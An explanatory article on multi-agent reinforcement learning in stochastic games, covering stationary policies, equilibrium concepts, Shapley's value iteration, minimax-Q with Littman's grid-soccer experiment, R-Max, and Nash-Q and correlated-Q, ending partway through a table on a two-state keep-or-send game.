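# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in stochastic games: stationary policies and the algorithms built on them

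## Stochastic games and the meaning of a stationary policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do, as with robot cars at a crossroads or players in a game of poker. The usual mathematical model is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953).

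Most algorithms in the field look for stationary policies, which are fixed rules for choosing an action based on the current state. This practice comes from single-agent theory, where an agent can do as well with a stationary policy as with any other. With several agents, the same conclusion requires assuming that the other agents also follow stationary policies, and in practice they usually don't.

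### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent in an environment that moves from state to state. An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a reward r(s, a), a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

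A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the two quantities satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

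The sum runs over all next states s′. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. At M the equation for stepping right is V(M) = 0.8 + 0.18 V(M), so V(M) is 0.976, and the same calculation gives 0.857 at L. Stepping left from M has a Q-value of 0.792, so the optimal policy is to go right everywhere. This policy is stationary and deterministic. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy of this kind, as Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in their monograph *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

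The calculation above requires the transition rule. Q-learning does without it. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values, and each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The table converges to the optimal Q-values if there are finitely many states and actions, every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof uses the fact that the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the distance to the optimal Q-values by at most γ. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it on past transitions stored in a replay buffer.

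Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They raise the probability of actions with high Q-values by moving the policy's parameters along the average of ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a). When a second learned function estimates Q, researchers call the policy the actor and that function the critic.

### Several agents: the stochastic game

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process by giving each of n agents its own action set Aᵢ and reward function rᵢ. It is a tuple (S, A₁…Aₙ, P, r₁…rₙ, γ, μ), where S is the set of states, P gives the transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor and μ is the distribution of the starting state. At each step all agents observe the state s and simultaneously choose their actions, which form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Agent i then receives rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is drawn from P(s′ | s, a). Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in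 a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gives the example of n firms that compete for a market and revise their strategies every period. In a turn-based game, a special case that matters for later results, each state has one controlling agent, and the other agents' actions there have no effect.

Shapley's original model had no discount factor. Instead, play stopped with some positive probability at every step, which kept the expected total payoff finite. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if the chance of stopping is always at least s and no payoff exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M/s. A constant stopping probability of 0.1 is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9.

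A stochastic game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a matrix game played repeatedly. With two players, the matrix is a table of payoffs with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. Stochastic games are also classified by their rewards. In a zero-sum game one agent's gain is the other's loss, in a cooperative game all agents share one reward, and in a general-sum game the agents' rewards can be related in any way.

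### Three classes of policy

Game theorists and reinforcement learning researchers classify policies by what they may depend on. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, sets out the classes as follows.

- A stationary policy is a function of the current state alone, πᵢ: S → Δ(Aᵢ), where Δ(Aᵢ) stands for the probability distributions over agent i's actions.
- A non-stationary Markov policy depends on the state and the step number, πᵢ: S × ℕ → Δ(Aᵢ).
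- A history-dependent policy may use every state and joint action so far, πᵢ: S × (S × A)\* → Δ(Aᵢ), where the star allows a record of any length.

Suppose a driver meets the same other driver at a crossroads every morning. "Yield with probability 0.3" is a stationary policy, "yield until Friday, then rush" is a non-stationary Markov policy, and "yield if the other driver yielded yesterday" is a history-dependent policy. Stationary policies are a special case of Markov policies, which are a special case of history-dependent policies. In a game with two states and two agents with two actions each, a stationary policy for one agent is two probabilities, one per state. After ten steps the same game has 2³¹ possible histories, about 2.1 billion, and a history-dependent policy can use a different probability for each.

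Farina notes that stationary policies are typically not optimal in a game that ends after a known number of steps, because the best behaviour usually changes as the end approaches. An endless discounted game looks the same from every step, so players no longer have this reason to change their behaviour over time. Discounting also limits how far ahead anyone needs to plan. With γ at 0.9, everything after the 46th step carries less than one percent of the total weight. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses this to represent non-stationary policies in finite space, by specifying the policy for a limited number of steps and using an arbitrary fixed rule after that.

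### Three meanings of "stationary"

The literature also uses "stationary" for things other than policies. A stationary environment has transition and reward rules that stay the same over time. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, mentions models that lack this property because the transition depends on the stage of play, and remarks that in the discounted case "the model itself is stationary". Papers on learning also use the word for the working assumption that the other agents' policies are fixed, so "stationary opponents" are opponents who have stopped learning.

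Something can easily be stationary in one of these senses but not in another. The rules of a stochastic game never change by definition, so the game is a stationary environment for anyone who tracks the whole joint action. But an agent that tracks only its own action may see the same move lead to different results from one week to the next, because another agent has changed its behaviour. An opponent who rushes on even days and yields on odd ones has a fixed policy that is not stationary.

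Over a whole run, a learning algorithm is formally a history-dependent policy, even if every policy it passes through is stationary. A Q-learning agent, for example, follows a stationary policy at any instant because it chooses its action by looking up the current state in its table. But the table depends on everything the agent has experienced, so over the run the agent's actions depend on its history as well as the current state.

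### Why fixed opponents give back a decision process

The case for the whole approach rests on one reduction. Suppose that every agent except i plays a stationary policy, and write π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others choose the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. Averaging over those actions gives agent i a reward and a transition rule of its own:

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

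When the other agents' stationary policies are fixed, agent i's expected rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the state and its own action, so agent i faces an ordinary MDP. Single-agent theory then applies, including Q-learning's convergence proof. The optimal policy of this MDP is a best response, meaning a policy that earns agent i the most it can get against those opponents. Because an MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, agent i has a stationary, deterministic best response. Memory would not help, because once the current state is known, the past does not affect what the others will do next. Daskalakis and colleagues state that against Markov opponents, the best response among all history-dependent policies is itself Markov.

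In a two-player zero-sum game from Garrido-Merchán, play alternates between states 0 and 1 whatever the players do, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In state 0, the row player wins 1 if the two actions match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, the row player receives 0 or 3 for its first action and 2 or −1 for its second, depending on whether the column player chooses its first or second action. Suppose the column player chooses its first action a quarter of the time in both states. The expected rewards for the row player's first and second actions are then −0.5 and 0.5 in state 0, and 2.25 and −0.25 in state 1. With the column player's policy fixed, the row player faces an MDP with these four rewards. The optimal policy is to play the second action in state 0 and the first in state 1, which is worth 13.29 from state 0. Choosing the first action 80 percent of the time in both states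 is worth 6.71 from state 0.

Now suppose the column player learns too. It keeps losing in state 0, so it raises the probability of its first action there from 0.25 to 0.75. The row player's two expected rewards in state 0 swap, so its best response changes to the other action. The game's rules are unchanged, but the row player no longer faces the same MDP. Its learned Q-values are now wrong in state 1 as well, because they include the discounted value of state 0. If the row player adapts, the column player has reason to switch back, and both can keep changing their policies in response to each other indefinitely.

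This is what researchers mean when they call a multi-agent learner's environment non-stationary. Q-learning's convergence proof requires updates that contract towards one fixed target, but here the target moves whenever another agent updates. Yang and colleagues add that, in practice, an agent cannot tell whether a change in reward came from its own action or from another agent's exploration. They also note that a replay buffer makes matters worse, because it keeps supplying transitions generated under the other agents' old policies.

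Yang and colleagues make an exception for games in which all agents share an interest, where they hold that each agent can safely act selfishly and stationarity still holds. That seems too generous, because a partner's policy affects an agent's expected reward even when the two share it. In a cooperative three-action game that Garrido-Merchán analyses, the best joint action gives a reward of 10, but an agent whose partner still explores at random gets an average of −3.33 for its half of that joint action. The safest-looking action averages 1.33 and leads to a joint reward of 4.

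### Equilibrium

When nobody's policy is given in advance, "optimal" has no meaning for one agent alone, and researchers look for an equilibrium instead. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies π₁, …, πₙ, with each agent randomising independently, in which every policy is a best response to the others:

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′

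A stationary joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating on its own, whatever the starting state. A weaker definition requires this only on average over the starting states. Approximate versions allow an agent to gain up to some small ε by deviating.

When the other agents' policies are stationary, each agent faces an MDP, so if no stationary policy does better than its current one, no history-dependent policy does either. To check a stationary equilibrium, one therefore only needs to compare each agent's policy with other stationary policies. However, when several agents remember past play, they can sustain outcomes that no stationary equilibrium reaches, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

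A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) relaxes the requirement that agents randomise independently. It is a joint policy π: S → Δ(A) that may coordinate the agents through a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and play something else. The standard example is a traffic light. Suppose a driver gets 2 for rushing while the other yields, 0 for yielding, and −10 in a crash. A light that lets each driver through half the time gives both an average of 1. If one driver follows the light and the other decides in advance always to rush, the one who rushes gets 2 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4. Always yielding gives 0, so both drivers do better to follow the light. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the agents randomise independently.

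Shapley proved that stationary equilibria exist in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. Such a game has a value, an amount that the first player can guarantee and the second can stop the first from exceeding, and both can do this with stationary policies. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with both this theorem and the first general dynamic model of a game. In the two-state example, the row player's value from state 0 is 4.74, far below the 13.29 it earned against a careless opponent, and the equilibrium policies randomise in both states. Shapley's argument also gives a procedure for finding the value, and this procedure later became the basis of minimax-Q.

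Fink extended the existence result in 1964 to any finite number of players with general-sum rewards, and M. Takahashi published a proof in the same journal issue. Farina gives a short version of the argument, which defines a map on sets of stationary policies. For each agent and state, the map computes how much each action would improve on the current value if the agent took it once. It then shifts probability towards the actions with a positive gain and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The map is continuous on a closed, bounded, convex set, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it maps some set of policies to itself.

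At that point no action can have a positive gain. An agent's value in a state is the average of its actions' Q-values, so at least one action that it plays has no gain, and a positive gain for any other action would reduce the probability of playing that one. Each agent's policy therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the MDP that the others' policies create, so it is a best response. Unlike Shapley's proof, this one does not show how to find the equilibrium, and the computation needed to find one turns out to be a serious obstacle.

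### When agents cannot see the state

So far every agent has observed the full state. In a partially observable stochastic game, agent i receives only an observation oᵢ, whose probability depends on the state and the joint action. If all agents share one reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Under partial observability, an agent's best source of information is its action-observation history, the record (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of its own observations and actions.

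For a single agent, a summary can replace that record. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" puts the probability of the left room at 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The agent only needs to remember that probability. With two agents, that probability is not enough, because each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on a history it has never seen.

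Deep learning methods usually handle this with a recurrent neural network, whose internal state summarizes the history so far. Such a policy is not stationary in the strict sense, because the same observation can lead to different action probabilities. But once training stops, the same history always produces the same probabilities, so the policy is stationary over histories. The network's memory normally resets after each episode (one run of the game from start to finish), so the agent can react to what a partner did earlier in the same episode but not to what happened in previous ones.

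### Joint actions and three ways of training

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. For each state, a table of Q-values for joint actions needs that many entries, while ten separate tables, one per agent, need 50 in total.

Independent learning uses the small tables. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. This relies on the assumption that the other agents' policies are fixed, which can fail.

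Fully centralised training uses one controller to pick the joint action. If the agents share a reward and the controller sees the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a very large action set, and non-stationarity disappears. But the controller has to stay in contact with every agent while they act, and the approach makes little sense for agents with opposed interests. The agents also cannot always carry out the learned solution separately. If "both go left" and "both go right" are equally good, two agents who choose independently may go in opposite directions.

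Much recent work uses centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) as a compromise. During training, the algorithm uses information from all agents, often through a critic that takes the global state or the joint action as input. After training, each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations, so the critic is no longer needed. Conditioning on the joint action removes only part of the non-stationarity. The reward rᵢ(s, a) and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on the agents' policies, but a Q-value also includes rewards from later steps, which depend on policies that keep changing.

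## Minimax-Q and the grid soccer experiment

Michael Littman published Minimax-Q, the first Q-learning algorithm for stochastic games, in 1994. In a two-player zero-sum game, it learns the policy that does best against the worst possible opponent. That policy depends only on the rules of the game, so the learner's target stays fixed when its opponent updates. The algorithm combines Q-learning with the procedure from Shapley's 1953 proof that zero-sum stochastic games have a value.

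### Shapley's value iteration

Call the player who collects the reward the maximiser and the player who pays it the minimiser. Suppose both already knew V(s′), the value of every state they might reach next. Their choice in state s would then be an ordinary matrix game with these entries, where a is the maximiser's action and o the minimiser's:

Q(s, a, o) = r(s, a, o) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′)

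The value of a matrix game is the largest average payoff that the row player can guarantee by choosing rows at random with suitable probabilities. Shapley's procedure starts from any guess at V, such as 0 in every state, and repeats three steps:

1. Fill in the matrix of every state, using the current guess for V.
2. Solve each matrix game.
3. Take the resulting values as the new guess.

Suppose a game has one state and two actions per player. If the actions match, the maximiser gets 1 and the game ends. If they differ, the maximiser gets 0 and the players play again, with a discount factor of 1/2. The matrix has 1 in the two matching cells and V/2 in the other two, where V is the current estimate of the state's value. By symmetry both players choose each action half the time, so the new estimate is (1 + V/2)/2. Starting from 0, the estimates are 0.5, 0.625, 0.656, 0.664. The true value is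 the solution of V = (1 + V/2)/2, which is 2/3.

The process converges because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than d, the value of the matrix game changes by at most d, because each player can keep its old probabilities and lose no more than d. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in any state. The matrices built from them differ only in the future values, which the procedure averages and multiplies by γ, so their entries differ by at most γD, and so do the new guesses. If one guess is the solution, D is the largest error in the other. Two solutions would differ by at most γ times their own difference, so they must be the same. With γ at 0.9, 22 rounds cut the error at least tenfold. In the matching game the error falls by a factor of four per round instead of two, because half of all plays end the game.

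The policy usually changes along with the values. Raghavan works through a game in which the maximiser receives 3 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second, and the game stays in the same state. If their actions differ, the maximiser receives 0 and the game moves to a state with value 0. With a discount factor of 1/2 and an initial guess of 0, the first round gives a value of 0.75, and the maximiser plays its first action with probability 0.25. Repeating the rounds until convergence raises the value to about 1.07 and the probability to about 0.30.

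If the first guess is 0, the guess after k rounds is the exact value of a game that stops after k steps. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves that the players have optimal Markov policies in such a game. In the discounted game that never stops, a player can solve each state's matrix game with the true V and use the resulting probabilities at every visit, which gives an optimal stationary policy. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* justify this by stopping the game after t steps and paying out V for the state the players would reach next. In the shortened game, these probabilities guarantee the player V of the starting state. The real game differs only in what happens after step t, and discounting makes that difference vanish as t grows.

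*Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a bound on the effect of small errors. If a player's choice in every state is within ε of optimal for that state's matrix game, its stationary policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal overall. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 10ε.

### Why the policy may have to be random

Against a fixed opponent, an agent always has a deterministic best response, but an optimal policy in a zero-sum game must do well against an opponent who knows it. If the maximiser in the matching game always plays the first action, the minimiser can always play the second, and the maximiser gets a payoff of 0. The maximiser can guarantee 2/3 by tossing a coin to choose each action.

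Turn-based games such as backgammon and Go don't have this problem. Each player sees the other's move before answering, so neither has to guess it, and both have deterministic optimal policies.

### The algorithm

Shapley's procedure needs the transition rule. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), removes that requirement in the same way that Q-learning does for a single agent. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a, o) with an entry for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action, so it has to see what the opponent did. (Later zero-sum methods for independent learners drop this requirement.) In words, the algorithm runs as follows:

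1. Set every Q(s, a, o) and every V(s) to 1, let the policy π choose uniformly at random in every state, and set the learning rate α to 1.
2. In state s, pick a random action with a small fixed probability. Otherwise draw an action from π(· | s).
3. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Replace Q(s, a, o) with (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γ V(s′)].
5. Solve the matrix game Q(s, ·, ·) by linear programming. Store the optimal probabilities as π(· | s) and the value as V(s).
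6. Multiply α by a decay factor slightly below 1, and return to step 2.

The linear program in step 5 finds probabilities π(a | s) and the largest number v such that Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o, where the sum runs over the agent's own actions. Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions for the agent and three for the opponent. The first action is worth 500, 150 or 375, depending on the opponent's choice, and the second 175, 450 or 200. Always playing the first action guarantees 150, and always playing the second guarantees 175. Mixing them 53 to 47 guarantees 292.

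Solving a linear program at every step takes a lot of computation, and Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough. *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Frénay and Saerens, 2008) later replaced the linear program with a small gradient step on the policy and reached the same quality of play at a similar speed.

### The soccer experiment

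Littman tested the algorithm on a toy version of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a 4 by 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. Each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the other player. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board, with possession decided at random. The discount factor is 0.9. There are 760 states (20 × 19 positions and two possible owners of the ball), so the minimax-Q table has 19,000 entries and a Q-learning table has 3,800.

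An attacker needs to act randomly when a defender stands directly between it and the goal. A clever defender can block any deterministic choice forever, because standing in the square the attacker tries to enter also wins the ball. An attacker that chooses at random between waiting and stepping sideways will eventually get past.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. One learner of each type played against a random player and the other against a learning copy of itself. Littman then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents, for 100,000 steps per opponent. The first was the random player. The second was a hand-built deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, which beat the random player in 99.5 percent of its games. The third was a new Q-learner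 trained to beat that particular policy. To imitate discounting, Littman gave each step a 10 percent chance of ending the game in a draw. The table shows the share of games won, out of those that ended in a goal.

| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against a copy | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% of 6,500 | 99.3% of 7,200 | 99.4% of 11,300 | 99.5% of 8,600 |
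| Hand-built player | 48.1% of 4,300 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 76.3% of 3,300 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0% of 4,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 | 0.0% of 5,500 | 0.0% of 1,200 |

All the learned policies perform about equally well against the random player. The two Q-learners perform very differently against the hand-built player, which Littman attributes to luck. The one trained against a copy of itself happened to learn a defence that was perfect against this opponent, and a slightly different opponent could have reversed the result.

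The challenger test comes closest to measuring worst-case performance, which minimax-Q is designed to optimize. Freezing a policy turns the game into an MDP for its challenger, so Q-learning's convergence guarantee applies to the challenger, although a million steps may not be enough to find the best response. In a fair game, an optimal policy should at least break even against any challenger. The minimax-Q policies won only 35.0 and 37.5 percent of their games, so they had not converged. Littman's description of the better one as beatable "but only barely so" is generous. The two policies trained with Q-learning scored no goals against their challengers.

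The two 0% results differ more than they appear to. The players maximise goals scored minus goals conceded, and win percentages don't show how rare the goals were. The Q-learner that trained against a copy conceded about 1,200 goals in 100,000 steps and scored none. The minimax-Q policy that trained against a copy scored about 1,650 and conceded 2,750, a net loss of 1,100, and the other minimax-Q policy had a net loss of about 1,290. By this measure those three policies are roughly level, and only the Q-learner that trained against the random player, with a net loss of 5,500, is clearly worse. The experiment shows convincingly that a deterministic attack can be shut out, but it is weaker evidence that minimax-Q had a better goal difference overall.

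Frénay and Saerens ran a cleaner comparison on a similar 5 by 4 game, repeating it ten times. They measured each learner's average return against a reference policy trained with minimax-Q for a million steps, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Q-learning averaged about −0.2 after training against a random player and about −0.1 after training against a learning copy. A version of minimax restricted to deterministic policies averaged about −0.08 after training against the random player. Minimax-Q averaged about 0, whichever opponent it trained against. Since the reference was itself a minimax-Q player, a score of 0 means that the learner matched it, but doesn't prove that either was unbeatable.

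### Should the learner stop learning?

Uther and Veloso objected to freezing the agents' policies. An agent that keeps learning can change its behaviour once an opponent starts to exploit it, so it may not need a random policy. They built a larger soccer game on a hexagonal grid and had Q-learning play minimax-Q for 100,000 games, with both sides learning throughout, and repeated this 20 times. Q-learning learned much faster, and minimax-Q narrowed the gap in the second half of the games but never quite closed it. They argue that Q-learning did well because its constant updates made it switch between actions often enough to approximate the optimal random mix. They accept that minimax-Q's explicitly random policy has the advantage once learning stops.

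Part of minimax-Q's slow start came from Uther and Veloso's choice to start the table at 0. Minimax-Q assumes that the opponent will play whichever move looks worst for the agent, so a single untried opponent move, still valued at 0, could hide the value of a winning position. They addressed this by giving each untried entry the lowest value already seen for the same agent action. Littman had started the table at 1, which avoids the problem. A converged minimax-Q player should also break even with any opponent in a fair game, apart from the effect of the few random moves that both sides made for exploration. Q-learning's lead therefore mostly reflects how slowly minimax-Q learned.

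Littman had raised the adaptive alternative in the 1994 paper and pointed out that an opponent can lead such an agent into learning a poor policy and then exploit it. In the 2019 paper *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman agreed that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thought it reasonable to want a good policy that no longer learns, since supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning have the same standard. Littman concluded that both setups have their place. Littman's test is the relevant one for someone who has to deploy a fixed policy. At any given moment a Q-learner's preferred move is a single action, and an opponent who can predict it will win. Minimax-Q's opponent in the hexagonal game did not search for such patterns, so Uther and Veloso's result doesn't show how a continual learner would do against one that did.

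Minimax-Q trades higher payoffs against weak opponents for safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it plays the equilibrium strategy even against exploitable opponents. Against the careless column player in Garrido-Merchán's two-state game, this strategy earns almost two thirds less than a best response.

### The convergence proof and R-Max

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. Littman and Szepesvári proved it in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996). They replaced the maximum in Q-learning with a general operator that summarises the values of the actions, and showed that the algorithm still converges if the operator is a non-expansion, meaning that changing its inputs by at most d changes its output by at most d. The maximum is a non-expansion, and so is the value of a matrix game, by the first step of Shapley's argument.

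The convergence conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning, except that the agent must now visit every combination of state, own action and opponent's action infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The soccer experiment's schedule doesn't satisfy this because it shrinks the rate by a constant factor at each step. The rates therefore have a finite sum (about 217,000), and updates would eventually fade out. The theorem also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still describes the finite-time analysis of minimax Q-learning as largely underexplored.

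The visiting condition is awkward because the agent controls only half of each joint action. A good opponent has no reason to try its bad moves, and an uncooperative one can keep the agent away from whole parts of the game, so a policy frozen after such training may play very badly elsewhere. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, solved this problem with an algorithm that builds a model of the game as it plays:

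1. Assume that every untried joint action pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays it forever.
2. Compute the best worst-case policy for this optimistic model and follow it for T steps.
3. Record what each joint action leads to. After enough trials, replace the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies and compute a new policy.

An opponent cannot stop the agent from either learning or earning a high reward. If it steers play towards unknown joint actions, the agent learns about them. If it keeps play among known ones, the model is accurate there, and the agent collects the high reward that the model predicts. The agent doesn't need to know which is happening. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent's average reward gets close to the best that it could guarantee with full knowledge of the game. The number of steps needed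 is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the required accuracy, and the time that a good policy takes to reach its average reward. The agent has to see the opponent's actions and know the maximum reward in advance.

Littman calls these guarantees "so much nicer" than those of minimax-Q. They count mistakes over the agent's whole life, so they also remove the need for a separate test phase. However, the bounds are enormous. For a game with 760 states, rewards between 0 and 1, a T of 50 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ trials of each joint action in each state.

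### Why zero-sum games are the easy case

All of this relies on two properties of zero-sum games. Every equilibrium has the same value, and a player's policy from one equilibrium is also in equilibrium with the opponent's policy from any other. To see why, let u(x, y) be the maximiser's payoff when the players use policies x and y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Because x is a best response to y, u(x, y) is at least u(x′, y). Because y′ is the minimiser's best response to x′, u(x′, y) is at least u(x′, y′). So u(x, y) is at least u(x′, y′), and swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse. All four payoffs are therefore equal, which makes x and y′ best responses to each other.

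In minimax-Q, every solution of a state's zero-sum matrix game yields the same V(s), so the update has a definite target. The equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so each player can compute its own policy without agreeing with the other on which equilibrium to play. The crossroads game has neither property. In one of its equilibria the first driver rushes and in another the second does, and if each driver picks the equilibrium it prefers, they crash. In general-sum stochastic games, the choice of equilibrium in one state also changes the values of earlier states, so solving each state's matrix game and passing the value back can fail.

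## A two-state game in which Q-values do not determine the equilibrium

Three algorithms proposed between 1998 and 2003 extend minimax-Q to general-sum games by replacing only the value of the zero-sum matrix game with another kind of equilibrium payoff. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a two-state game on which all three fail. The game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, but a learner that knows all of the equilibrium's Q-values still can't work out the equilibrium policy from them.

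### Nash-Q, friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

In a general-sum game, each agent i has its own table Qᵢ(s, a) over joint actions. In each state, the agents' tables form a one-shot game called the stage game. The algorithms update each table as minimax-Q does, but differ in how they compute Vᵢ(s′), the value of the next state to agent i.

- In Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, Vᵢ is agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. An agent needs everyone's table to find one, so it has to observe the others' rewards as well as their actions.
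- In friend-or-foe Q, from Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, an agent that treats the other as a friend uses the largest entry in its own table. An agent that treats the other as a foe uses the minimax value.
- In correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Hall published in 2003, Vᵢ is agent i's payoff in a correlated equilibrium. Here a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. A selection rule picks one such equilibrium, for example the one with the largest total payoff.

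Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that Nash-Q converges under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, plus one of two restrictions. Either every stage game that arises during learning has a joint action that is best for every agent, or every one has a saddle point, meaning an equilibrium at which no agent loses if the others deviate. The agents must also always update from an equilibrium of that kind. In the first case, Vᵢ is a maximum, as in ordinary Q-learning. In the second, all saddle points of a stage game give each agent the same value, by the argument that gives a zero-sum game a single value.

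The crossroads game has two deterministic equilibria, worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) to the two drivers. If the drivers always choose the equilibrium with the larger total, raising one payoff from 2 to 2.01 can flip their choice and move a driver's value from 2 to 0. Minimax-Q's convergence proof needs a rule under which values never change by more than the payoffs do, but here the value changes by 200 times as much.

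Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample to a lemma in Hu and Wellman's original 1998 proof and proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the repaired conditions apply to every intermediate table. They argued that a game is very unlikely to meet these conditions and that it is hard to check in advance whether it does. They also found few natural examples beyond zero-sum and shared-reward games, where learning already worked.

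In practice Nash-Q often converged anyway. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games for two players, and the stage games that arose in both violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In a comparison of offline learning, Nash-Q agents were also more likely than single-agent Q-learners to find a jointly optimal path.

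Friend-or-foe Q always converges because the max and minimax operators are both non-expansions, but the result need not be an equilibrium if the friend-or-foe label is wrong. Correlated-Q had only experimental support at first. In slides for a 2006 talk, also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich list a proof that the Nash and correlated versions of value iteration reach stationary equilibria in zero-sum and common-interest games, which leaves out most general-sum games.

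### The keep-or-send game

In the game of Zinkevich and colleagues, player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2, while the other player waits. The mover either keeps play in the current state or sends it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Mover's action | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 moves) | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
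| 1 (player 1 moves) | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 moves) | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 moves) | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 wants player 2 to keep, so that play stays in state 2. Player 2 wants player 1 to send as often as possible, because each send gives player 2 a reward of 3. A player who always keeps in its own state earns 1 per step there, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. The next table gives each player's value in the state it controls, for all four pairs of deterministic stationary policies.

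| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value in state 1 | Player 2's value in state 2 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 4 | 4 | Player 1, from 4 to 9 |
| Send | Keep | 9 | 4 | Player 2, from 4 to 5.14 |
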